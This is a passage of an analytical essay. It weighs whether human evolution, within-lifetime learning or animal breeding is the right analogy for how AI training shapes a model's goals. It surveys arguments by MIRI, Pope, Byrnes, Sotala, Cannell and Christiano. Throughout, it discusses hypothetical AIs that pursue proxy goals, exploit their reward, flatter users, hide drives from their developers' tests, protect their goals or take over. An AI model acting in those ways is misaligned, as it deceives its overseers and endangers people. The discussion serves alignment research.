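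MIRI also sets a looser requirement than internal search. By its definition, an AI shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, whatever the mechanism. MIRI argues that nothing can succeed at long, complicated tasks without doing this. Hubinger and colleagues concede that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals. The looser requirement is easier for an AI to meet, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion, because an AI could work persistently all day on a task its user set that morning and have no long-term goals of its own.

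### Three strengths of claim

Defenders of the analogy make different claims, and the same writer may move from a cautious claim to a bold one within a paragraph.

The most cautious version of the argument is an existence proof that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. The human case is enough to show this, because one counterexample refutes a general rule. Hanada's notes go about this far, saying that nothing guarantees a match between a system's objective and the one used to train it. One objection is that natural selection arguably selected people for mating, finding food and making allies, and people do want those things. But selection favoured mating only when it produced young, a distinction that human desire largely ignores. The existence proof therefore stands, and it is useful against anyone who thinks that rewarding good behaviour must produce a good character.

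A bolder version of the argument treats proxy goals as the default expectation. MIRI says that AIs are far more likely to end up with unpredictable proxies than with the objectives developers train them on. It points out that inclusive fitness was a simple, exact target and that humans didn't end up pursuing it, and it concludes that optimizing for a target "doesn't generally" produce minds that optimize for it. One case can't show what generally happens. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for someone who starts with no idea how often something happens, turns one occurrence in one trial into a two-in-three chance next time. That would give the default some support, but the formula applies only if evolution and gradient descent are trials of the same kind, which the critics deny. Other species add little evidence, since the same process made them all and few of them plan. So the default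 has to rest on the second and third premises as claims about neural networks, with the human case as an illustration.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest version of this case. According to AI Frontiers' summary of their book, they think developers will almost certainly fail to give an AI drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. That estimate depends on several claims, but MIRI's leadership could not reasonably put it so high without being very confident that developers will fail in this way.

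The way people became kind gives some reason to expect an AI's wants to be strange. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors learned to predict their neighbours by using their own brains as a template, and that this is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has no similar brain to use as a template, so it would have to learn about human pain from the outside, and could do so without wincing. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a second run of evolution, from about the jellyfish stage, would not produce human values again. These are reasonable guesses, though nobody can run the experiment. As with Sable, to be nearly certain of a bad outcome we would also have to show that almost any want would be bad for people, and the human case can't show that.

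### Whether the differences matter

*The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) is a dialogue about the evolution analogy between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir says that human evolution is our only example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, which is what AI companies are now attempting. Critics object that training a neural network is very unlike breeding animals for millions of years. Doomimir grants that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but he does not think the differences affect his conclusion that a process that rewards something does not automatically produce a mind that pursues it.

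This is a sound defence of the existence proof, because a counterexample does not have to resemble the next case. Simplicia agrees, and says she would not have believed the rule that Doomimir has refuted. She thinks training for something does produce it for some targets and methods, and that people can find out which. She cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Researchers examined its workings and found that it had learned a genuine method for adding. Doomimir replies that this success depends on the particular task, test and way of searching for a solution, and is little evidence of what a powerful mind would want.

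He also has examples from breeding. When breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive. This is good evidence for the second and third premises, because bullying was another way to outrank the other hens and evidently an easier change than laying more eggs. Breeding is closer to AI training than human evolution is, because people do the selecting deliberately. Simplicia thinks a breeder who considered carefully what the selection rewarded need not have been surprised.

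Simplicia's main point is about supervision. Natural selection acts only on which genes spread, so it kept whatever odd drives helped them spread. Developers can supply billions of examples of the outputs they want, which leaves far fewer solutions open. Doomimir answers that early humans would also have seemed to be doing a good job of maximizing fitness. Simplicia thinks that aliens watching those humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir says sane aliens could, and that they would also predict that today's chatbots will care about three things he has no words for. Here Davis reaches the real disagreement, which evolution cannot resolve. Proxy goals can arise despite the differences between natural selection and training, but those differences affect how often they will.

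Some defenders do not accept that the differences are large. Elmore, who has a PhD in evolutionary biology, writes in *AI is found, not designed* that natural selection is basically the same process as gradient descent, since both are local searches that climb step by step towards better results. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, they advise care with biological analogies because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. Natural selection had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and they think it can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection writes into genes in a thousand generations.

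Yudkowsky and Soares take it as bad news that gradient descent has more room to work with than natural selection did. A complete guide to lying would not fit in so few genes, so natural selection made some people genuinely honest, which was simpler. A neural network has room for the guide. But the extra room could also help. MIRI defends the evolution analogy by saying that deep learning, like evolution, finds minimal, simple solutions first and builds on them. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that natural selection favors simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Both claims can be true, and the second makes it less likely that a network will settle for a crude proxy.

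Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that early humans could not have learned from their senses that DNA exists, so a human who cared about spreading genes would have needed the whole idea written into the genome. It was much easier for evolution to make humans seek sweetness and avoid pain, because the senses detect these almost directly. They conclude that it is especially hard to make a system want the real target when its inputs contain little information about that target. A language model's training text, by contrast, contains many explanations of what it means to be honest or to help someone.

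## The case that evolution is the wrong comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks gradient descent should be compared not with evolution but with within-lifetime learning, the changes that experience makes in one person's brain. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he points out that natural selection acts on genes, which do not contain a person's values. Genes contain instructions for growing a brain that can learn, with circuits that make some experiences rewarding and others painful, and values form later as that brain learns. Gradient descent directly changes an AI's parameters, which is where its values would be if it had any. Pope thinks we can learn roughly nothing from evolution about how hard it will be to give an AI good values.

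### Two levels of learning

On Pope's account, human values form in two steps. Over many generations, selection shapes a genome, which sets the brain's learning rules and the kinds of experience it finds rewarding. Then, within one lifetime, those rules and a person's experiences produce that person's values. Two sisters with similar reward circuits can grow up to love different foods, people and causes. Someone who knew everything about a person's learning rules, reward circuits and experiences would learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of the species.

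Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, drew much the same picture in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The code that engineers write corresponds to the genome, training corresponds to within-lifetime learning, and the trained player corresponds to an adult. Evolution has no counterpart inside the program because the engineers have taken its place. Applied to the stages of making a language model, the scheme looks like this:

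| | In people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the learner | Selection shapes a genome that specifies brain regions, learning rules and reward circuits | Engineers write the training code, including the network's layout, the loss and the reward |
| Learning by prediction | The brain learns to anticipate what the senses will deliver | Pretraining on human text |
| Learning from examples | Imitation and teaching | Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour |
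| Learning from reward | Pleasure, pain and other people's approval strengthen some behaviour and weaken the rest | Reinforcement learning |
| Using what was learned | Thought and action from moment to moment | Running the finished model, usually with fixed parameters |

The levels are not fully separate. Pope acknowledges that the genome wires a few things directly, such as heartbeat control, and in some animals it wires a great deal. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the example of the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. In Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a network built-in abilities that reinforcement learning can then work on. Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge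 itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, since the network also develops circuits for learning from the text in front of it.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning. In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he notes that models start from random parameters and read trillions of words, while a child starts with a partly organised brain and hears far fewer. This is a fair point about how models acquire skills, but for where goals come from, it matters more whether a process adjusts the goals themselves and whether the learner can already understand what it is being rewarded for. In both respects, training a language model looks more like learning within a human lifetime than like evolution.

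Byrnes's essay also forecast how general AI would be built, and that part now looks less accurate. He defined the evolution analogy strictly, as a prediction that an automated search would find the AI and do the real design work, and that the resulting AI would be intelligent without the search still running. He argued that these would not all be true of a truly general AI, which he thought would likely have to keep learning as it worked. Engineers still write the learning algorithms, as he expected. But gradient descent found the methods by which language models reason, engineers understand those methods poorly, and the models carry out long tasks with fixed parameters. His comparison of code with the genome does not depend on the forecast.

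### A concept nobody had

Pope also explains why people don't want to spread their genes, and his explanation doesn't depend on a general rule that selecting for something fails to produce a mind that wants it. Selection can only act on differences between individuals, and no ancestral human had the idea of inclusive fitness, so none could value it more than their neighbours did. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point about DNA, but Pope goes further and concludes that evolution had next to no chance of giving people fitness as a goal. He compares evolution to someone who has to land a plane at a particular airport but can only change the shape of the fuselage at take-off, and doesn't know where the airport is.

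The AI researcher Alex Turner gave Pope a reason to think that people also can't learn, during their lifetime, to value something they have no concept of. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value fitness. Children learn early what lollipops and people are, so they easily come to value them.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay from 2026, argues that to be in evolution's position, developers would have to give an AI its goals by choosing only the layout of the network and the settings of the training run, then accept whatever values it picked up from its surroundings. Nobody is trying to do that, so evolution's failure at such a hard task is very weak evidence about an easier one.

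The argument that people lacked the concept is strong for fitness in the abstract and weaker for things close to it. Ancestral people had the ideas of a child and a sister, and selection attached powerful feelings to both, but it left sexual desire largely unaffected by whether sex leads to a child. In the discussion under the essay, its writer agrees that evolution could have made people much more obsessed with babies, and suggests that this would have had drawbacks. That may well be true, but then the missing concept is only part of the explanation, and the rest is that a rough proxy was good enough.

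Unlike early humans, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty, kindness and its developers' hopes before anyone rewards it for anything. Rewarding an honest answer can therefore strengthen thoughts that are already about honesty.

A model can know what people want without wanting it, however. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes the brain as running two learning algorithms, one that improves a person's picture of the world and one that uses reward to change what the person desires. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala adds to someone's knowledge without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant gives them a new desire. By this account, we can't tell whether a model is honest from how well it understands honesty, since a confidence trickster can understand it well too. Pope's argument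 survives this reply because it requires only that the model has the idea, so that reward can attach to it.

The text that teaches a model about honesty also covers graders, rewards and how companies train models. People couldn't come to want fitness because they had no concept of it, but a language model can have the concept of a high score. So the missing-concept argument suggests that an AI is less likely to develop a proxy goal like a sweet tooth, but it also removes one reason to doubt that we could get the kind of AI Cotra described, which wants reward itself and behaves well to get it.

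### What the taste for ice cream proves

In the interview Pope was answering, Yudkowsky said that evolution built people to want things like honey and cooked gazelle, and that ice cream then suited their taste buds better than anything in the ancestral environment. Pope describes the same history step by step. Selection left people with reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When a modern child eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out. Companies then profit by making foods that set off the circuits strongly.

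The child came to like ice cream because eating it brought reward, which is how reinforcement learning is expected to work. The only lesson Pope finds for AI is that developers shouldn't reward their systems for bad actions. He doesn't claim this is easy, because the reward often comes from a trained model that its makers don't fully understand.

Pope also thinks that the ice cream story misuses the idea of distribution shift. It treats the savannah as training and the modern world as deployment, but nobody alive today grew up on the ancestral savannah. Our ancestors were different learners who grew up with gazelles instead of ice cream, so it is no surprise that their tastes differed from ours. A takeover story needs a single system that behaves well during training and badly afterwards, and he says the ice cream story has no such system.

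If Pope is right, the sweet tooth illustrates a different problem. As a product of evolution, it resembles the maths models that always chose A, because the measure of success was sound but the learner picked up something correlated with success instead. If we look at one person's learning, it is more like the boat that circled the lagoon, because the reward was given for the wrong thing and the learner pursued it.

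Pope's critics replied that developers could easily make the same mistake. A rule for giving reward, whether a taste bud or a program that grades answers, responds to anything that meets its conditions, including things its designer never imagined. Even a designer who knows exactly what result they want can miss some of the wrong lessons that the training examples allow. Pope has a good answer, at least for a system still in training. Selection could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can think up temptations in advance, watch how a model responds, and change the reward or the examples. However, this works only for bad behaviour that developers see and recognise as bad.

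Another reply is that if an AI keeps learning after deployment, its reward mechanism will operate without anyone checking each case. Its makers will then have set the mechanism but not the individual rewards, as evolution did. Developers could avoid this by keeping the AI's parameters fixed during deployment, recording the events it failed to predict, and retraining it on them under supervision. The AI would lose whatever it could have gained by learning on the job, so companies may not always be willing to do this.

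Pope also says little about the people who invented ice cream. They could not have been rewarded for eating it before it existed. They presumably combined sugar, cream and cold because they knew that people liked rich and sweet things. Pope allows for such cases elsewhere, when he divides the possible sources of a behaviour into direct reward for that behaviour and everything else, which includes combining parts that training rewarded separately. As he says, the child who likes ice cream is an example of direct reward. The inventors' case, though harmless, is closer to what the takeover stories describe.

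### A designer who means well

Byrnes agrees that within-lifetime learning is the right comparison but still expects AIs to end up with odd goals. He argued this in an online exchange about Soares's claim that trained minds will care about correlates of the training signal "in weird and specific ways". Byrnes imagined that a demigod called Ev had designed the human brain on the savannah 100,000 years ago, with the aim of giving humans high inclusive fitness.

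Ev starts with a powerful learning algorithm, so that humans can learn to understand the world and act sensibly in it. The algorithm needs a reward function, which she designs carefully. She doesn't want humans to injure themselves, so she builds a system that detects injury and makes it painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and connects it to a reward whose strength depends on hunger. She tests the design on the savannah, fixes some faults, and leaves the humans alone for 100,000 years.

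When the designer returns, she finds people who refuse to walk under ladders, care where Jupiter is in the sky, and have strong opinions about tattoos. Some dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce their hunger or Adderall to change their attention. Her sweetness detector now responds to cola. The drive she gave humans to explore their surroundings now leads them to sit indoors exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Each part of her design was reasonable. In hindsight, she should have foreseen some of this, but she could hardly have predicted it in detail.

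In the analogy, Ev stands for the programmers and adult humans stand for the finished AIs. Her long absence stands for a time when AIs act on their own and invent new technologies without detailed human approval. The example is a good answer to the view that the trouble with evolution was its lack of foresight, since people still surprise Ev even though she has foresight and works on the correct level.

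The Ev example is a weaker answer to Pope's point about supervision. Ev tests her design on the first humans, but the people who surprise her grow up after she has left, and she never corrects any of them. Developers can examine, correct and retrain a model before letting it act alone. The example also covers 100,000 years and thousands of generations, each learning afresh from a culture that earlier ones had changed, so it does not show a single trained mind drifting from its original goals. Byrnes assumes that AIs will eventually be left to themselves and will go on changing their circumstances. Ev's story gives much less reason to worry about an AI whose parameters stay fixed and whose developers replace it every few months.

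### What people learn to want

Pope thinks human learning is a closer and better-documented comparison than evolution. Billions of people have grown up with different brains and different experiences, whereas the human species evolved once, in conditions nobody can now observe in detail. He once gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight in his thinking about how goals relate to training, and evolution about 4 percent. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

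People do not usually come to want the reward signal itself. Pope imagines offering someone a button that would stimulate their brain's reward circuits as strongly as possible but would also kill a family member they love. Most people would refuse to press it, because they care about the family member. That person's company was rewarding in the past, but they don't see it as a means of getting reward. Similarly, someone who grew up loving dogs probably does not want a future without dogs.

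Turner gave the general argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He describes reward as a signal that changes an RL agent by strengthening whatever computations came before it, though people often speak of reward as the thing the agent is trying to get. A robot that receives reward for putting away rubbish becomes more inclined to put away rubbish, and need not care about the reward itself. Turner concludes that RL agents will not, by default, mainly value reward.

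Turner's argument is right about what reward does, but its conclusion depends on what the agent was thinking when it was rewarded. If a capable model often reasons about how graders will mark its work, and that reasoning leads to high marks, then training will strengthen the reasoning through the mechanism Turner describes. Unlike small agents, language models can reason this way.

Byrnes sees a steadier pressure towards reward. He argues that the brain's desires match its reward function better and better as learning continues, so an AI that learns in the same way will tend to find and exploit faults in its reward. People avoid this partly through foresight. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, so his reward circuits have never taught him to want them. A capable AI could likewise protect its present goals by avoiding experiences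 that would change them, which is welcome if those goals are good but dangerous otherwise. Training may leave the AI with rough proxies if learning stops early, or teach it to exploit the reward if learning continues for long enough, and Byrnes offers no neat solution.

Lionel Page, who writes about the evolution of human psychology, gives a reason to expect proxies in any creature that has to make its own decisions. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (2026), he considers how a designer could build an agent that copes with a complicated world. The designer can't write instructions for every situation because there are too many, and the agent would get stuck in a loop when something unexpected happened, like a character in an old video game. Giving the agent the designer's ultimate goal won't work either, at least for animals, which would face the same impossible calculation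 as the child with the stubbed toe in Hubinger and colleagues' example. Feelings such as hunger and affection avoid this calculation by letting an animal judge an action without knowing how many descendants it will lead to.

Page's argument is about how hard it is to make decisions, so Pope's objection doesn't apply to it. But the argument is weaker for language models, because "Would the user be happy with this?" is an easier question for a model to consider than "How many grandchildren will this give me?" is for a squirrel. Feelings also don't have to be the solution. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe human curiosity as a set of instincts about what is worth investigating, which evolution kept because they worked. A machine that understood why it is sometimes useful to look into odd things could investigate them without enjoying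 it.

The human record looks reassuring partly because most people are kind to one another, and Byrnes doubts that ordinary learning explains this kindness. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes much of it to Approval Reward, his name for an innate part of the human reward function that he thinks plays an outsized role in morality and self-image. In *Perils*, he imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant.

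If an AI is rewarded only for visible behaviour and breaks a rule without getting caught, it learns that breaking the rule was a good idea. Byrnes thinks human compassion resists being eroded in this way because the brain learns what a suffering person is like when people are present and stops updating that knowledge when they are not. Developers would have to build something similar on purpose, and nobody knows exactly how.

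Pope would put more weight on the data. He thinks that learning processes are simple compared with what they learn from, and that powerful AIs will learn largely from human writing, so their minds should resemble ours more than people expect. Byrnes thinks kindness depends on a special kind of reward, whereas Pope thinks a learner can pick up much of it from examples. Current chatbots often behave kindly without any innate compassion, which is some evidence for Pope's view. The evidence would be stronger if it covered situations in which a model could gain a lot by being unkind and expected nobody to find out.

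### Which premises survive

The premise that many different drives would give the same results in training does not depend on evolution. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restated it in the comments without mentioning any animal. You can train a network to a low error without knowing how it achieves that, so you can't predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. Developers can rule out some of the wrong drives by varying the examples, as Mishra and colleagues did when they shuffled the answers, but they need to know which drives to rule out.

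AI training also selects on results. The pretraining loss depends only on the model's predictions, and the rewards in later training depend mostly on its answers. If Byrnes is right about compassion, human learning is an exception, because thoughts as well as actions can trigger the compassion reward. So switching the comparison from evolution to human learning weakens the premise for people but leaves it largely intact for AI.

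The case against the comparison most weakens the premise that the process seldom finds a drive towards the target itself. The main evidence from humans was that people do not care about fitness, and Pope can explain most of this by our ancestors' lack of the concept and the many steps between genes and values. Defenders of the premise therefore have to rely on arguments about neural networks to show that proxies are easier to learn than the target. Hubinger and colleagues argue that networks learn to pursue proxies first. This is plausible for a small agent that starts with no knowledge, but less convincing for a language model that has read about the target, the proxy and the connection between them before reinforcement learning begins.

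Pope and Yudkowsky agree that training a system to do something rarely makes it want to do that thing. Pope observes that the human visual system learns throughout life to predict what it will see, yet nobody wants to sit in a dark room where the predictions would be perfect. He later admitted that this was slightly overstated, because people may learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings. But he disputes that the wants that do arise will be alien, because in people they are mostly recognisable from what each person has found rewarding.

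The last premise is that new circumstances will expose the difference between a drive and its target. If each modern person counts as a newly trained learner, this premise loses its best-known example, the human taste for sweets. It remains plausible, because an AI will certainly meet situations that its training did not include, but defenders need evidence about single systems that move from one setting to another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution here to estimating the casualties of an ongoing war from the average of past wars, when reports from the war itself are available. Researchers can train a model, change its situation and watch what it pursues. Even a poor experiment of that kind is more direct evidence about the premise than the human taste for sweets.

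## The case that evolution's record is reassuring

Pope and Byrnes think evolution is the wrong comparison. Other critics accept the comparison but think the usual reading of evolution's record is too pessimistic. Kaj Sotala argues that people still want most of what natural selection favoured, and Jacob Cannell argues that humanity is one of evolution's great successes. Paul Christiano and others think AI training is closer to animal breeding, in which somebody watches the results and corrects them.

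### What selection selected for

Sotala's argument is about what fitness measures. He imagines owning 100 moths and breeding them to be paler. For simplicity, one gene controls colour and comes in a light and a dark version. Each moth has two copies. In his example 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, so 120 of the 200 copies are light. He breeds all the moths with two light copies, three-quarters of the mixed ones and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones:

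fitness of the light version = 5,400 / 120 = 45

fitness of the dark version = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The owner wanted pale moths. The two fitness values measure how strongly he favoured each version of the gene, and whichever version he favoured would have had the higher value. Sotala therefore finds it odd to say that the breeding optimized the moths for fitness. Fitness is calculated the same way when birds select the moths by eating them.

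In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Most peppered moths in England were pale until factory soot made dark ones harder for birds to see, and pale ones became the majority again when the air got cleaner. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and outreproduces them, but once every bush has become a tree, they all shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

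Sotala concludes that selection favoured many particular desires rather than a single target that people could have missed. These include desires for sex, children and children's safety, and people still have them. He adds that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Training an AI to care about human values seems to him more like selecting people to care about their children, which most parents still do. Developers can also keep their criterion fixed and need not mix in dozens of competing desires, so an AI's values might last better than ours. He offers this as weak evidence and is cautious about all such analogies.

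One critic replied that the colours of wild moths are not arbitrary. When a breeder picks a colour, that choice determines which moths are fit, but in the wild a colour spreads only if it helps moths survive and reproduce. It is therefore reasonable to say that selection favours survival and reproduction, and favours colours only as a means. This reply seems right, and if so, selection again has a fairly stable target that human desires can miss.

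Sotala's account is also hard to test, since we can describe almost any lasting human desire as one that selection favoured. Its testable claim is that these desires survived farming, cities and computers. That is true of people, but it is reassuring about AI only if training instils the right desires to begin with. A chatbot that learned to flatter its users could go on flattering them in new situations, just as parents have gone on loving their children.

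Sotala accepts a modest version of the evolution argument, that a drive keeps operating after its consequences have changed. He rejects the stronger claim that history shows an AI will by default veer off catastrophically. His critic pointed out that old drives can lead to entirely new actions. For example, curiosity, fear of death and kindness eventually led people to wipe out smallpox, which no ancestor could have attempted. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood the motive and cheered. They probably would have, but they shared the drives behind it, and people might not share an AI's drives.

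### Humanity as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell judges evolution by how many copies of human genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He thinks it is a mistake to complain that people do not consciously try to spread their genes, because conscious intent was never the only mechanism. Selection built in many overlapping drives, which could fail in most individuals without harming the species. Some people, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, have consciously wanted descendants, and their genes would have spread if the other drives had failed.

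Cannell argues that evolution's counterpart to an AI catastrophe would be a species that became intelligent and then died out because it no longer cared to reproduce. If that were common, he would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and they have found none. He concedes that we would not be here to notice if our own ancestors had failed in this way, but says other species' failures would have left traces. However, we know of only one species that built cities, and as a commenter pointed out, the lack of other ruins may mean only that such intelligence is rare.

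Other commenters objected to the score. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the population doesn't grow. Suppose gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but every copy of A in the population slightly reduces everybody's offspring. Gene B gives its carriers slightly fewer offspring, but every copy slightly increases everybody's. If the habitat limits the population's size, A spreads to every member and B disappears, even if the species then dies out. Measured by relative frequency, people who could easily have more children and choose not to are failing. Cannell calls this a quibble, since humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure and the outcome that matters for AI is extinction.

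Byrnes, in the same discussion, agreed that people have done much better than fail completely. But he noted that human history so far fits many different accounts of what evolution "rewards", such as copies of DNA molecules or copies of the same information in any form. If people one day moved their minds into computers, the number of DNA copies would fall to zero, while the number of copies of the information might rise sharply. Cannell replied that nobody can count a future failure as evidence. That is fair, but it also means that his evidence covers only the period before people had the technology to leave their biology behind.

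A more serious limit is that Cannell measures success across a whole species, where one person's lack of interest in children hardly matters because billions of others make up for it. Most takeover stories, however, follow a single AI whose copies share the same goals, so their faults would not average out. Cannell has conceded that his comparison breaks down if one AI suddenly takes over the world, which he likened to a medieval person acquiring powerful magic. He estimated a 50 to 90 percent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by evolution's standard, and said this leaves a high chance of disaster.

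Human genes also had an advantage that people will not have with AIs. People must stay alive to pursue any goal, and their bodies carry their genes, so even someone who wants only fame or chocolate has to preserve a copy of those genes. An AI could keep running and pursue its goals without keeping any people alive.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also defends the human record, starting from what a gene is. Copying the whole genome a few extra times in each cell would barely burden an animal, yet selection does not favour it. What matters is how widely a trait spreads, so people who hope to pass on something of themselves to their children want nearly what selection favours. The essay suggests that our supposedly misaligned drives led to industry and so to a much larger population, and that there might have been fewer people if they had cared more about reproduction. A commenter doubted that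 anyone could test this suggestion. Births are easy to count, and on that measure he judged that people do far better than chance but far worse than they could. He would probably call an AI that did similarly on its training signal misaligned, though he thought the analogy was a poor guide to the question.

### The breeder's advantages

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting disaster, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares AI training to breeding. He thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He considers breeding a closer analogy and says it suggests a "much more tentative conclusion". He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the current range of human abilities.

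Christiano makes this point in only a few sentences of a long list that he describes as mostly stated without argument. A later LessWrong post, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, supplies the argument. Breeders choose their animals' surroundings, as developers choose the text a model reads and the tasks it practises. Breeders also decide which behaviour counts as success, and can change their minds when they see something they dislike. It makes sense to judge dogs by whether they behave as people wanted, rather than by whether they try to maximize their number of descendants, and by that standard they have turned out well. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

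The next step in the argument is that gradient descent is a better tool than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and can then only accept or reject whole animals. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to every batch of examples. It also produces networks that can represent complicated ideas, such as what people want from a companion, which nobody could write into a dog's genes.

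The post then argues that, in one respect, breeding is a better analogy for AI training than human learning is. People's brains sometimes reward them for cruelty or cheating, and parents cannot switch those rewards off, but a developer can choose the reward. The post therefore expresses hope for AIs that behave better than people do, just as breeders have produced dogs too small to survive in the wild.

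Developers control the reward less completely than this suggests. Brain rewards are hard to change but familiar, whereas a reward given by a trained model may have faults that nobody has noticed. The post itself mentions chatbots that confirm users' delusions, and attributes this to a training objective that favoured pleasing people.

Boudry and Friederich explain that breeding differs in principle because people control reproduction, which is how biologists usually define domestication. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to build, copy and release. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the traits breeders select for may not be good for everybody else. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

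### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known breeding experiment of this kind began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk. His team took 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In each generation, they bred about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females, choosing only foxes that were friendly to a human experimenter, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. They occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to prevent inbreeding.

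Most of the original foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both. *Human Social Evolution* reports that after several generations, the foxes approached people willingly. The tame line now has about 300 breeding animals, which play with people much as puppies do.

The team selected only for behaviour, but the foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails, shorter legs and snouts, and new coat patterns, and they began to mate outside the usual season. According to *Evolution of the sheep coat*, their brains also became smaller, and more than half of the foxes showed such changes after 50 years. Breeders can therefore get exactly the behaviour they wanted along with many changes they did not intend.

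Biologists disagree about how much of this can be attributed to tameness. *Fear and Foxes* points out that the Russian farm foxes had ancestors on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where foxes had already bred in captivity, and calls the evidence for a standard set of domestication traits problematic. *Being a Dog* says the founding population had already undergone more than 50 generations of selection for docility. Another paper rejects tameness as the cause in its title, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. The foxes are good evidence that breeding can change temperament quickly, but weaker evidence that selecting for one trait must produce a particular set of others.

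*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* says that a response to selection within ten generations strongly suggests that the variation already existed among the founders. Belyaev's team mostly brought together what was there. Fine-tuning a language model may work similarly. Before fine-tuning, a pretrained model can imitate both helpful and hostile characters, and fine-tuning makes the helpful ones more likely. That would help explain why developers could make chatbots polite so quickly, but it gives less reason to expect that they can easily produce a character better than any in the pretraining text.

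An experiment on red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of farm chickens, is less encouraging. Researchers bred the birds for reduced fear of people. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that they became calmer, explored less and tolerated one another better, but were just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. The review concludes that domestication typically changes how easily a behaviour is triggered and leaves the basic behaviour in place. If training affects AIs in the same way, a model could stop misbehaving in every test its developers set and still have the drive that caused the misbehaviour, which a stronger temptation could bring out.

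### What the breeder cannot see

Some of the foxes' side effects, such as curly tails, were easy to see, and the team could have selected against them. Others, such as smaller brains and lower levels of stress hormones, came to light only because researchers measured them. The difficulty is with traits that nobody checks. In a passage quoted by Boudry and Friederich, Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. He meant that natural selection was more powerful than human selection, but for AI the remark is a warning, because the goals that worry people are internal.

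Some defenders of the evolution analogy argue that AI training may leave a model with glaring faults that its developers' tests don't detect. They compare these faults to a tiger's coat, which is bright orange even though tigers hunt by stealth. The tiger's prey can hardly tell orange from green, so the coat was free to become conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. The defenders add that bulldogs and pugs have trouble breathing even though dog breeders start with an animal they know well, and that a neural network could vary in many more ways than a dog.

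Critics answer, much as Simplicia does in Davis's dialogue, that developers' vast supply of examples leaves far less room than this, especially since gradient descent tends to find simple functions. But the simplest function that fits the examples may not be the one the developers had in mind, so they still have to know which examples to supply.

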